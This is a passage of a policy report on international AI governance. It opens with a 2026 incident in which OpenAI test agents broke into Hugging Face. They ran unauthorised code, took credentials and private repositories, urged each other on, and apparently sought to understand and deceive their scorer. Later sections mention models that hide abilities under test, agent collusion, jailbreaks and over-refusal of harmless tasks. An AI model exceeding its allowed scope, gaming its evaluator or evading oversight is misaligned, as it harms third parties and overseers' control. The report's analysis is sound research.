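| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

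Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI made the connection only after finding Hugging Face credentials among its agents' activity. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

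METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production workers, the server processes that handle datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data.

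The agents' behaviour also bears on how AI systems influence one another. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. The agents' written reasoning often described the attack as outside their task. OpenAI describes a case in which one agent paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Controls designed for one agent at a time may miss this kind of pressure, just as a test of one trading agent would miss a market cascade.

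Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets its users download, so the failure spread from one company to another but apparently not to the many developers who depend on Hugging Face. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one step in a chain of failure does not support the whole chain. The July intrusion is strong evidence that agents can leave their network and break into another organisation's, but much weaker evidence of how far the damage would spread from there.

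### What remains disputed

OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already had the hidden data and believed the scorer would reject the way they had obtained it. OpenAI also reports that many agents kept attacking for this reason, so the two accounts partly agree. The scorer did not check how agents obtained the data, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The difference in motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

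The number of models involved is also in doubt. OpenAI names two (its released GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage). In July, Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cited an unnamed source who put the number at three. OpenAI's later count is better documented, though outsiders cannot fully check it.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, says in WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that people decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of an AI acting on its own takes attention away from the company. Staff also let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, which supports his point. But he goes too far in saying that the AI simply followed its instructions. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some wrote in their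 reasoning that doing so was probably outside the permitted scope.

The outside investigators could settle only some of this. OpenAI set the inquiry's dates and agreed its seven questions with them, and they spent six days on site. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced how they drafted the report, but they stand by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

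### Why countries underinvest in prevention

A safeguard at the source of a failure also protects people in other countries, who pay nothing for it. Suppose five countries can each buy a safeguard that costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 30, spread evenly across all five. Each safeguard is then worth 6 to each country, whoever buys it. A country that buys one alone pays 10 for a benefit of 6, a net loss of 4. If all five buy one, each pays 10 for a benefit of 30, a net gain of 20.

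| Other countries that buy | Net gain if this country buys | Net gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 |

In every row, a country is 4 better off if it does not buy. Five governments that each consider only their own citizens will therefore buy nothing, even though each country would be 20 better off if all five bought. A promise alone does not solve the problem, because a country that breaks it while the other four comply gains 24 instead of 20. An agreement works if a country that breaks it would lose more than the 4 it gains, for example because the others would then stop buying too.

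Real countries differ in size. A country that would suffer half of the harm gains 15 from its own safeguard, so it will pay 10 for one without any agreement. With these numbers, any country that would bear more than a third of the harm has reason to act alone. Smaller countries then benefit without paying, and the world gets some prevention but less than it could. In the model, every country also has a safeguard to buy, but in reality only a few countries have frontier developers within their jurisdiction.

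A government also has more reason to act when the harm falls mainly at home, an effect similar to that of size. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the United States had good reason of its own to prevent the July intrusion. A developer's home government has less reason to act when the developer's customers and likely victims are mostly abroad.

If courts held a developer liable for all 30 of the harm, wherever it occurred, the developer would spend 10 on the safeguard out of self-interest. But the victims would first have to identify the developer, win a case, possibly in a foreign court, and collect the money. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance, so liability is least effective against the largest disasters.

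The assumption that each safeguard works regardless of what other countries do is also doubtful. If a single gap let the failure through, all five safeguards might be needed to prevent any of the total harm of 150. A country whose four neighbours had already acted would then gain 30 by spending 10, so it would buy the safeguard willingly, but it might not if it doubted that the others had really acted. It needs evidence that they have complied more than it needs a penalty for not complying itself.

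Governments' actions so far loosely fit the model. The World Internet Conference's assessment found that most of the countries it covered had relatively well-prepared institutions, but evident gaps in emergency response and in sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders. The model would predict the cross-border gaps, because much of the benefit of that work goes to other countries. But the work is also new and difficult, and the assessment used only public information, so the finding does not show that governments are deliberately leaving it to others.

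### The case for national resilience first

Sceptics of new international arrangements can point out that ordinary security measures would have prevented much of the harm seen so far. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the main lessons of the Hugging Face intrusion are not new. Organisations should isolate any system that runs untrusted code, give each account only the access it needs, replace credentials often and watch how automated accounts behave. On this view, the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but its methods were familiar.

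Resilience also avoids much of the underinvestment problem because those who invest in it benefit directly. A hospital that can switch to a backup protects its own patients, whatever caused the failure and wherever it began, and a bank with a second provider benefits even if no other bank has one. A country short of money and specialists could reasonably fund these measures before sending experts to international meetings about frontier models.

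This is a good argument about what to fund first, but a weaker one against cooperation. Business Standard's unnamed sources said the agents took hours to carry out an attack that would take a talented hacker a couple of weeks, which leaves defenders less time to respond. A backup also fails if it depends on the same model as the system it replaces, and finding out whether it does may require information from a foreign provider. In his August letter, Bailey stressed financial firms' ability to recover. In November he also called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after release.

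National resilience also does not stop a failure at its source. Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems on 13 July, but only OpenAI could shut them down, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's network until 19 July.

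## Reliability: trusting high-impact systems built abroad

An AI system can also do harm by giving wrong answers where people rely on it, even when no attacker is involved and the harm does not spread to other systems. A hospital, court or grid operator that buys such a system from abroad often sees only its inputs and outputs, and cannot check how the developer trained it, which tests it passed or what the last update changed.

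Most countries face this problem as importers of AI. According to the United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's co-chair told the Geneva session that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. A member of the UN's scientific panel said at the same session that developing countries rely on technologies they cannot inspect, audit or adapt to their own cultures. Access alone would not solve this, because testing requires specialists. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Urvashi Aneja, who founded a research studio in Goa, calls the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides.

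### What an average hides

Suppose a developer tests software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Of the test patients, 95% speak English and 5% speak Quechua. A hospital in the Andes, where half the patients speak Quechua, buys the software, and the developer later updates it.

| Patients ranked correctly | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 96% | 98% |
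| Quechua speakers | 60% | 50% |
| Developer's test (5% Quechua speakers) | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Andean hospital (50% Quechua speakers) | 78% | 74% |

The developer can truthfully advertise 94% accuracy even though the software fails two in five Quechua speakers. The hospital gets only 78% because its patients differ from those in the test. The update then raises the developer's figure but lowers the hospital's. The problem can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it, because it is visible only when someone counts the results by language.

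A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse in a hospital than its developer had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the tool's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the tool scored 0.63, whereas its developer Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The tool missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of those involved sepsis.

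These counts give an accuracy of about 80%. A tool that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time, because sepsis occurred in only 7% of the stays. A buyer therefore learns very little from accuracy alone when a tool looks for something rare. Latvia's delegate said in Geneva that AI in the country detects strokes with 93% accuracy. The system may well be excellent, but a buyer can't judge it without knowing how many strokes it misses and how many of the people it examines have had one.

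The Michigan study covers one hospital and one version of the tool, which Epic later revised. The hospital and Epic were also in the same country, so buying from abroad does not explain the gap between their figures. But a foreign hospital would have had even less influence over Epic.

### Small errors over long tasks

Reliability is harder to achieve when an AI agent carries out many steps in a row. If the steps are independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a failure about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time will do so about 90% of the time. A buyer could easily miss this difference in a short demonstration, because over ten steps the two agents would succeed about 90% and 99% of the time.

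Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes does better than the calculation suggests. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Clustered errors are easier to manage if the buyer knows in advance which tasks the agent will fail.

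METR summarises such results as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it predicts an agent will complete with a given probability. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used, so the 50% figure is rough. At 80% success, the horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A buyer who wants the agent to succeed four times in five, rather than half the time, can therefore give it tasks only about a fifth as long.

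Progress at 50% reliability may also be weak evidence of progress at higher reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file, shows the 50% horizon doubling from about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 66 to 70 minutes. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and METR sees very similar trends at the two levels over the longer run. METR also derives both figures from a single curve, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% figure, as one of its researchers explains in a note from METR (2026).

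A hospital or a power grid may need a success rate much higher than 80%. The METR note estimates that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more. Extending the curve through Mythos Preview's two figures to 99% would give a horizon of about four minutes, but this is only an illustration. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. Otherwise it could miss the one kind of task that makes the agent fail in practice.

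METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software work that a computer can score. In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met its standard for an employee. None of these tests measures how an agent would perform in a hospital, so a hospital buying one cannot rely on benchmark results alone.

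### What Korean and EU law require

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and sets duties for "high-impact AI". The Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes this as AI that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in specific areas, such as recruitment and loan screening. The Act has separate rules for "high-performance" models, which are trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A system can fall under both sets of rules, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

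The EU AI Act's "high-risk" category covers uses listed in the Act, including some in courts, emergency triage and electricity supply. It also covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for these products to 2 August 2028.

| | South Korea: high-impact AI | EU: high-risk AI |
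|---|---|---|
| Testing | Risk management plan; operators must make efforts to assess effects on fundamental rights | Tests before sale, against measures and thresholds that the developer sets in advance to suit the intended use |
| Records | Documentation of safety measures; explanation of results and summary of training data | Technical documentation, automatic logs, and instructions that state accuracy |
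| Human oversight | A way for people to supervise the system and intervene | A design that lets people override or stop the system; competent staff at the organisation using it |

The Korean duties are broader in wording and less specific about performance. Those listed in IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* include no set test of accuracy. Government agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed for their effects on fundamental rights, which creates an incentive to carry out these assessments. Suppliers who are unsure whether their system counts as high-impact can ask the science ministry. The duty to explain results may be the most useful one for someone whom a system has turned down for a loan. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the explanation must be "meaningful" and include the main criteria behind the outcome.

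Civil-society groups and industry both criticised the South Korean government's draft of the detailed rules for its AI Basic Act, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). The civil-society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and objected in particular to a narrow definition of the systems covered, while industry said the rules would hurt competitiveness.

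EU law comes closer to solving the importer's problem. The instructions must tell the buyer how accurate the system is, what circumstances could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. If the Andean hospital had been in the EU, it could have expected to learn about the Quechua results before buying, if the developer had measured them. After a substantial modification, the developer must also repeat the conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the legal requirements. But for most of the listed uses, developers do this assessment themselves. The full technical documentation is for the authorities, so the hospital would not normally see it.

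Both laws cover foreign suppliers. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch a product in Korea. A country with a large market can insist on such duties because suppliers want to sell there. A small country can copy either law, but a foreign developer may leave its market rather than produce the required documents.

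### The case for leaving it to national regulators

A country can check a system's reliability at the point of use regardless of what other countries do, which is not true of safeguards against misuse. A health ministry can refuse to buy a tool that performs badly on its patients, even if every other country buys it. National regulators already approve medical devices and vehicles, and they know the conditions in their own country better than an international body would. The Michigan researchers found the sepsis tool's weaknesses by comparing its scores with the hospital's own records, without needing to know how Epic had built it.

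Even under a common rule, each country would still have to test medical software on its own patients. Software that ranks patients well in New York may fail in Kabul because the patients speak another language and have different illnesses. These local differences also weaken a comparison with aviation that a senior EU data-protection official made in Geneva. He argued that flying is safe because the same rules apply in both cities, but an aircraft that is safe in one is mostly safe in the other.

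Sector regulators do not cover everything, however. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said in Geneva that a state may regulate AI strictly in banking, because it already regulates banking, but have no equivalent oversight in other sectors because no authority is responsible for it. She considered this gap easier to fix than the cross-border ones. A government can fix it alone by making an authority responsible.

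### What national regulators lack

A regulator can test a system's answers but cannot tell from them what data the developer used to train it. Latvia's delegate said that when Latvian researchers collected data for a multilingual European model, they had to remove millions of articles that came from a coordinated disinformation network. The delegate added that there is no common standard for recording where training data came from and no channel for warning others. A buyer of another model cannot tell whether its developer removed the same articles. Only the developer can provide that information, and a regulator abroad may have no power to demand it.

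Regulators also need notice of updates, because an approval applies only to the version they tested. Vehicle regulation offers a model. In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess and record whether a software update affects any approved system in the vehicle. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply, since a small change to a general-purpose model can affect thousands of uses unknown to its developer. A hospital can avoid unannounced changes by running a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but it has to find and repair faults itself.

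Finally, countries need test methods they can use on their own populations. The Andean hospital cannot reuse the developer's English results, but it could use the same procedure for choosing cases, counting missed emergencies and reporting results by group. In Geneva, Latvia asked for shared evaluation methods that reflect linguistic diversity, and government institutes have begun testing models together in several languages. A regulator that accepted a foreign certificate would save some work but would still need this local test.

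Shared methods would also let hospitals combine their results. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1 in 100 serious cases, a tester needs about 300 such cases with no misses, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. A hospital that sees 30 such cases a year would need ten years, and a major update could force it to start again. Ten hospitals with similar patients could do it in one year if they recorded results the same way. A hospital in a small country would have to find most of the other nine abroad.

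## Shared scientific assessment and safety research

Governments that disagree about AI policy can still work from a shared assessment of the evidence. If one government wants to license frontier models and another wants to leave developers alone, the assessment won't settle that argument, but it can keep them from also arguing about what the models can do. It also helps governments that can't do the work themselves. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

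Two international scientific assessments of AI came out in 2026. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit had asked for the first, the International AI Safety Report, and its second edition was published in February. The UN scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the Geneva meeting. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma": AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects, so governments must either act on limited evidence or risk acting too late.

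### How the two bodies work

The UK government commissioned the Safety Report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and AISI provides part of its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member (Bengio, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The 29 countries include China but not the United States. The nominees can be researchers rather than diplomats. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), for example, names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency.

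Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a group of senior researchers, the government nominees, companies and civil-society organisations comment on the combined text. The writing team adopts comments "where appropriate", so nobody outside it has a veto. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which know their own models best but have an interest in how the report describes them. The evidence had to be published before December 2025, about two months before the report came out.

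Governments have more influence over who writes the UN panel's report, but none over its text. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, including two Americans and two Chinese, in February 2026. Between their first meeting in March and the report's release, the members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They adopted the report by "broad consensus", meaning that no member has to endorse every point. The report does not identify which members disagreed with which points.

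The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after this first report, and at least one error suggests that the text needed it. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body of the report puts the figure at roughly 60%, counts from 1940, and limits the claim to the United States.

The panel worked quickly, so it could use newer evidence, including software flaws that frontier models had found that spring. Developers of the Firefox browser, for example, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But some of this evidence came from blog posts that the companies involved, including Anthropic, had published without peer review.

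When studies conflict, the panel reports both sides. For example, it cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect. It concludes that research does not yet support a clear answer. Governments that want to protect young workers and governments that want to promote AI can both accept that conclusion, but it gives them little guidance.

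### What the reports found

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more; some developers could not rule out that their models help novices make biological weapons | The same AI skills find software flaws for attackers and defenders; AI lowers the expertise needed for biological weapons, but the size of the risk is poorly understood |
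| Systemic risk | Effects of widespread AI use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices | A few suppliers dominate the market; AI agents that interact may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude |
| Reliability | Current methods reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses need | Models write fluently even when they are wrong, and do worse in most languages than in English |

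The reports largely agree about misuse, but the Safety Report uses "systemic risk" in a sense that differs from both its ordinary meaning and its meaning in EU law. Bengio and colleagues mean any risk that results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society. Their chapter on it covers labour markets and human autonomy, but not the risk that might worry a finance ministry, of many banks using one model. The United Nations panel comes closer to that problem when it warns that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge when many agents interact. OpenAI's agents interacted in this way in the Hugging Face intrusion less than two weeks later.

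The panel also cites evidence on reliability that matters to countries that import AI. In one study, machine translation into Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel concludes that such systems are not ready for high-stakes use until they have been adapted and tested for the language and setting. The Safety Report has a narrower scope. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition included, to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

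The reports make different claims about control, but both can be true. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. In July, the UN panel warned that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that violations were accumulating. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, violated the limits of their test, but people eventually stopped them.

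Agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate inquiries would be. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report several times, including for the evidence dilemma.

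### The comparison with climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much stronger role. Scientists write its full reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the scientists check that the wording still fits the science. A government that has agreed to every sentence will find it hard to dismiss the summary later. Neither AI body asks governments for this approval, so a government can easily ignore their findings.

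The IPCC gives up some content to win this acceptance. In 2014, governments removed figures grouping emissions by countries' income level from the summary on reducing emissions, though they stayed in the full report. Governments reviewing an equivalent AI summary might remove a chart showing which countries' models have the weakest safeguards.

Approval also takes time, though less than its critics might expect. Delegates met for two weeks to approve the IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change. The cutoff for new studies was the end of January, and the volume appeared in August. The gap between editions was much longer, as the previous volume on the subject dated from 2013.

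How much such delays matter for AI depends on how fast the models improve. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, readers would face the following gaps between the evidence and the newest models:

| Age of the newest evidence | Growth in task length since then |
|---|---|
| 2 months (Safety Report on publication) | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
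| 6 months (2021 climate volume on publication) | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| 14 months (Safety Report a year after publication) | 4 to 11 times |

Task length is only one measure of ability, and the trend may not last. But the table suggests that an annual report goes out of date mainly while readers wait for the next one. Skipping government approval saves months at most, and short updates during the year could save more. The UN panel plans thematic briefs for this purpose, on subjects such as child safety and financial markets, before its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Governments could still approve slower-moving parts, such as definitions and testing methods, line by line and leave new results to the scientists.

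Acceptance also depends on keeping policy out of the evidence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led from Beijing and Cambridge, combines data on AI incidents with a call for a UN-centred system. It also criticises export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking. An American official who supports those controls could easily use this criticism to dismiss the whole report, including its data.

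Formally, both assessment bodies avoid recommendations. Yet the UN panel calls a United Nations platform for dialogue with AI developers "one promising option" and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Secretary-General Guterres may help. Although these statements are mild, a government that distrusts the UN will notice that they come from a UN panel.

Without a summary that governments have approved, politicians can also choose what to emphasise. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the Geneva opening, Guterres told delegates that they now had "a shared base of evidence" and drew three warnings from it, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the erosion of truth. None of the three concerned misuse in cyberattacks or biology, which both reports cover at length.

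### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus, first drawn up in 2025, sets out what researchers should study next, whereas an assessment describes what they already know. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition after a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026. The edition had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of companies on both sides of the US–China rivalry: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on the American side, and Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei on the Chinese side. Government bodies from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU also contributed, but nobody from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is on the list of contributors.

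The contributors call three research priorities critical:

- **Misuse.** Researchers should look for ways to prevent cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and biological misuse, and to limit the damage when prevention fails.
- **Open-weight models.** Developers need safeguards that survive retraining. The safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out is filtering dangerous material from the training data before the model ever learns it.
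- **Models that undermine oversight.** Some models can tell when they are under test and may hide what they can do. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so researchers need ways to check the supervisor.

The 2025 edition divided research into three groups: assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. One example of resilience work is screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

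The document is less useful as a guide for spending. It adds long lists of further priorities for each policy area, from mental health to AI agents in the economy, without comparing their costs or likely benefits, and it commits nobody to fund any of them. Its contributors also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so in those cases developers needed stronger reasons to use them.

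### What rivals can share

The Singapore contributors believe that countries can often share safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025), which assesses whether cooperation in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The paper concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable.

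Verification does well on these questions. Suppose the United States and China wanted to check that a data centre was not training a model above an agreed size. Both would have to understand the method before they trusted it, so secrecy would defeat its purpose. Neither would need to hand over a model or explain how it trains one, and knowing the method would not make either side's models more capable. The remaining danger is that one side hides a back door in equipment it supplies to the other. The two countries could reduce this risk by sharing the design and building their own equipment separately.

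Detailed tests of dangerous abilities also fail this criterion. A good biological test contains hard questions about making pathogens, along with the correct answers, which could help a weapons programme. A country's results would also reveal how capable its best unreleased models are. The Singapore list calls for developers to retrain open-weight models for harm, to find out how dangerous they could become. This raises a similar problem, because a full account of the method would also show misusers how to do it.

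It is less clear whether governments would share research on reliability. The Singapore Consensus describes reliability as a main obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, so sharing a method that makes agents more dependable would also make a rival's products more valuable. A government that cares most about its lead would withhold the method, but it might share it if it worried more about a rival's agents breaking into its hospitals' computer systems.

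Even in a dangerous field, rivals could agree on how to choose test questions, how many attempts to give a model and how to score the answers, while each keeps its own questions secret. Each could then judge whether the other's testing method was sound, although their scores would not be strictly comparable because one side's questions might be easier.

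## Joint safety testing by governments

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network in San Francisco in November 2024 and have been comparing their test methods since then. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each member takes part through an AI safety institute or a similar public office. China is not a member, although its companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

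The members have published three joint tests. Every model in them is now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current AI. They are more useful as evidence of how hard it is for two competent institutes to get the same result when testing the same model.

### A new name without "safety"

In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set itself four tasks: researching risks, developing common testing practices, finding shared ways to interpret results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part. Members would share the results of their national tests only "as appropriate".

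The members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the aim was to make trust "the foundation of progress".

MLex reported the Network's change of name in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. Britain's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the US institute became CAISI that June. By October 2026 the US body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, states in *International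 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The Network's new name describes its work fairly, since it has always done less than the old name suggested. Its members concentrated on methods from the start, and in early 2025, under the old name, they warned that nobody should use their joint results to judge whether a model was fit for release. The Network's first guidance, published in July 2026, gives some support to the view that the new name marks a retreat from safety, because it is mostly about measuring what models can do and leaves out tests of safeguards. But members still test dangerous abilities outside the Network's exercises, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3's hacking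 skills in July 2026.

### How a joint test works

The members published their largest exercise in July 2025. They tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how the members went about it:

1. They chose the risks and divided the work. Singapore led on fraud and leaks, and Britain led on cyberattacks.
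2. They collected tasks, mostly from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. For the fraud and leak tasks, the agents had simulated tools, such as a mock search of a code library, so that a harmful action would have no effect on the outside world.
3. They translated 156 fraud and leak tasks and 132 tools from English into each of eight languages. Most institutes started with machine translation, which native speakers then checked.
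4. They fixed the settings, such as how much text an agent could produce and how random its choices were. For cyberattacks, three institutes first ran the same baseline test to check that their systems matched.
5. Singapore ran the fraud and leak tests in every language. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests.
6. Two other AI models judged each fraud and leak run, and so did people who knew the language. Singapore kept the models' verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human graders.
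7. The institutes counted how often the AI judges and the people disagreed, and looked for the reasons.

Tests are harder to translate for agents than for chatbots because the tools agents use are computer code. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent will search for someone who does not exist, and it may fail for a reason unrelated to its safety.

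Pass rates also need careful interpretation, because a low one can mean that an agent is dangerous, too cautious or not very capable. In one type of task, a user asks an agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks the user what to do. It fails if it posts the password, refuses the whole job or cannot work the tool. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

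### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large; Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks; two for cyberattacks |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | Over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards; also hacking tasks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
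| Main result | Institutes' scores for the same model differed by up to 9.4 points | On average, 85.1% and 73.7% of the two models' answers were acceptable | On average, the two agents passed 46% and 23% of the fraud and leak tasks |

In the February 2025 exercise, safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these. Both models, however, protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

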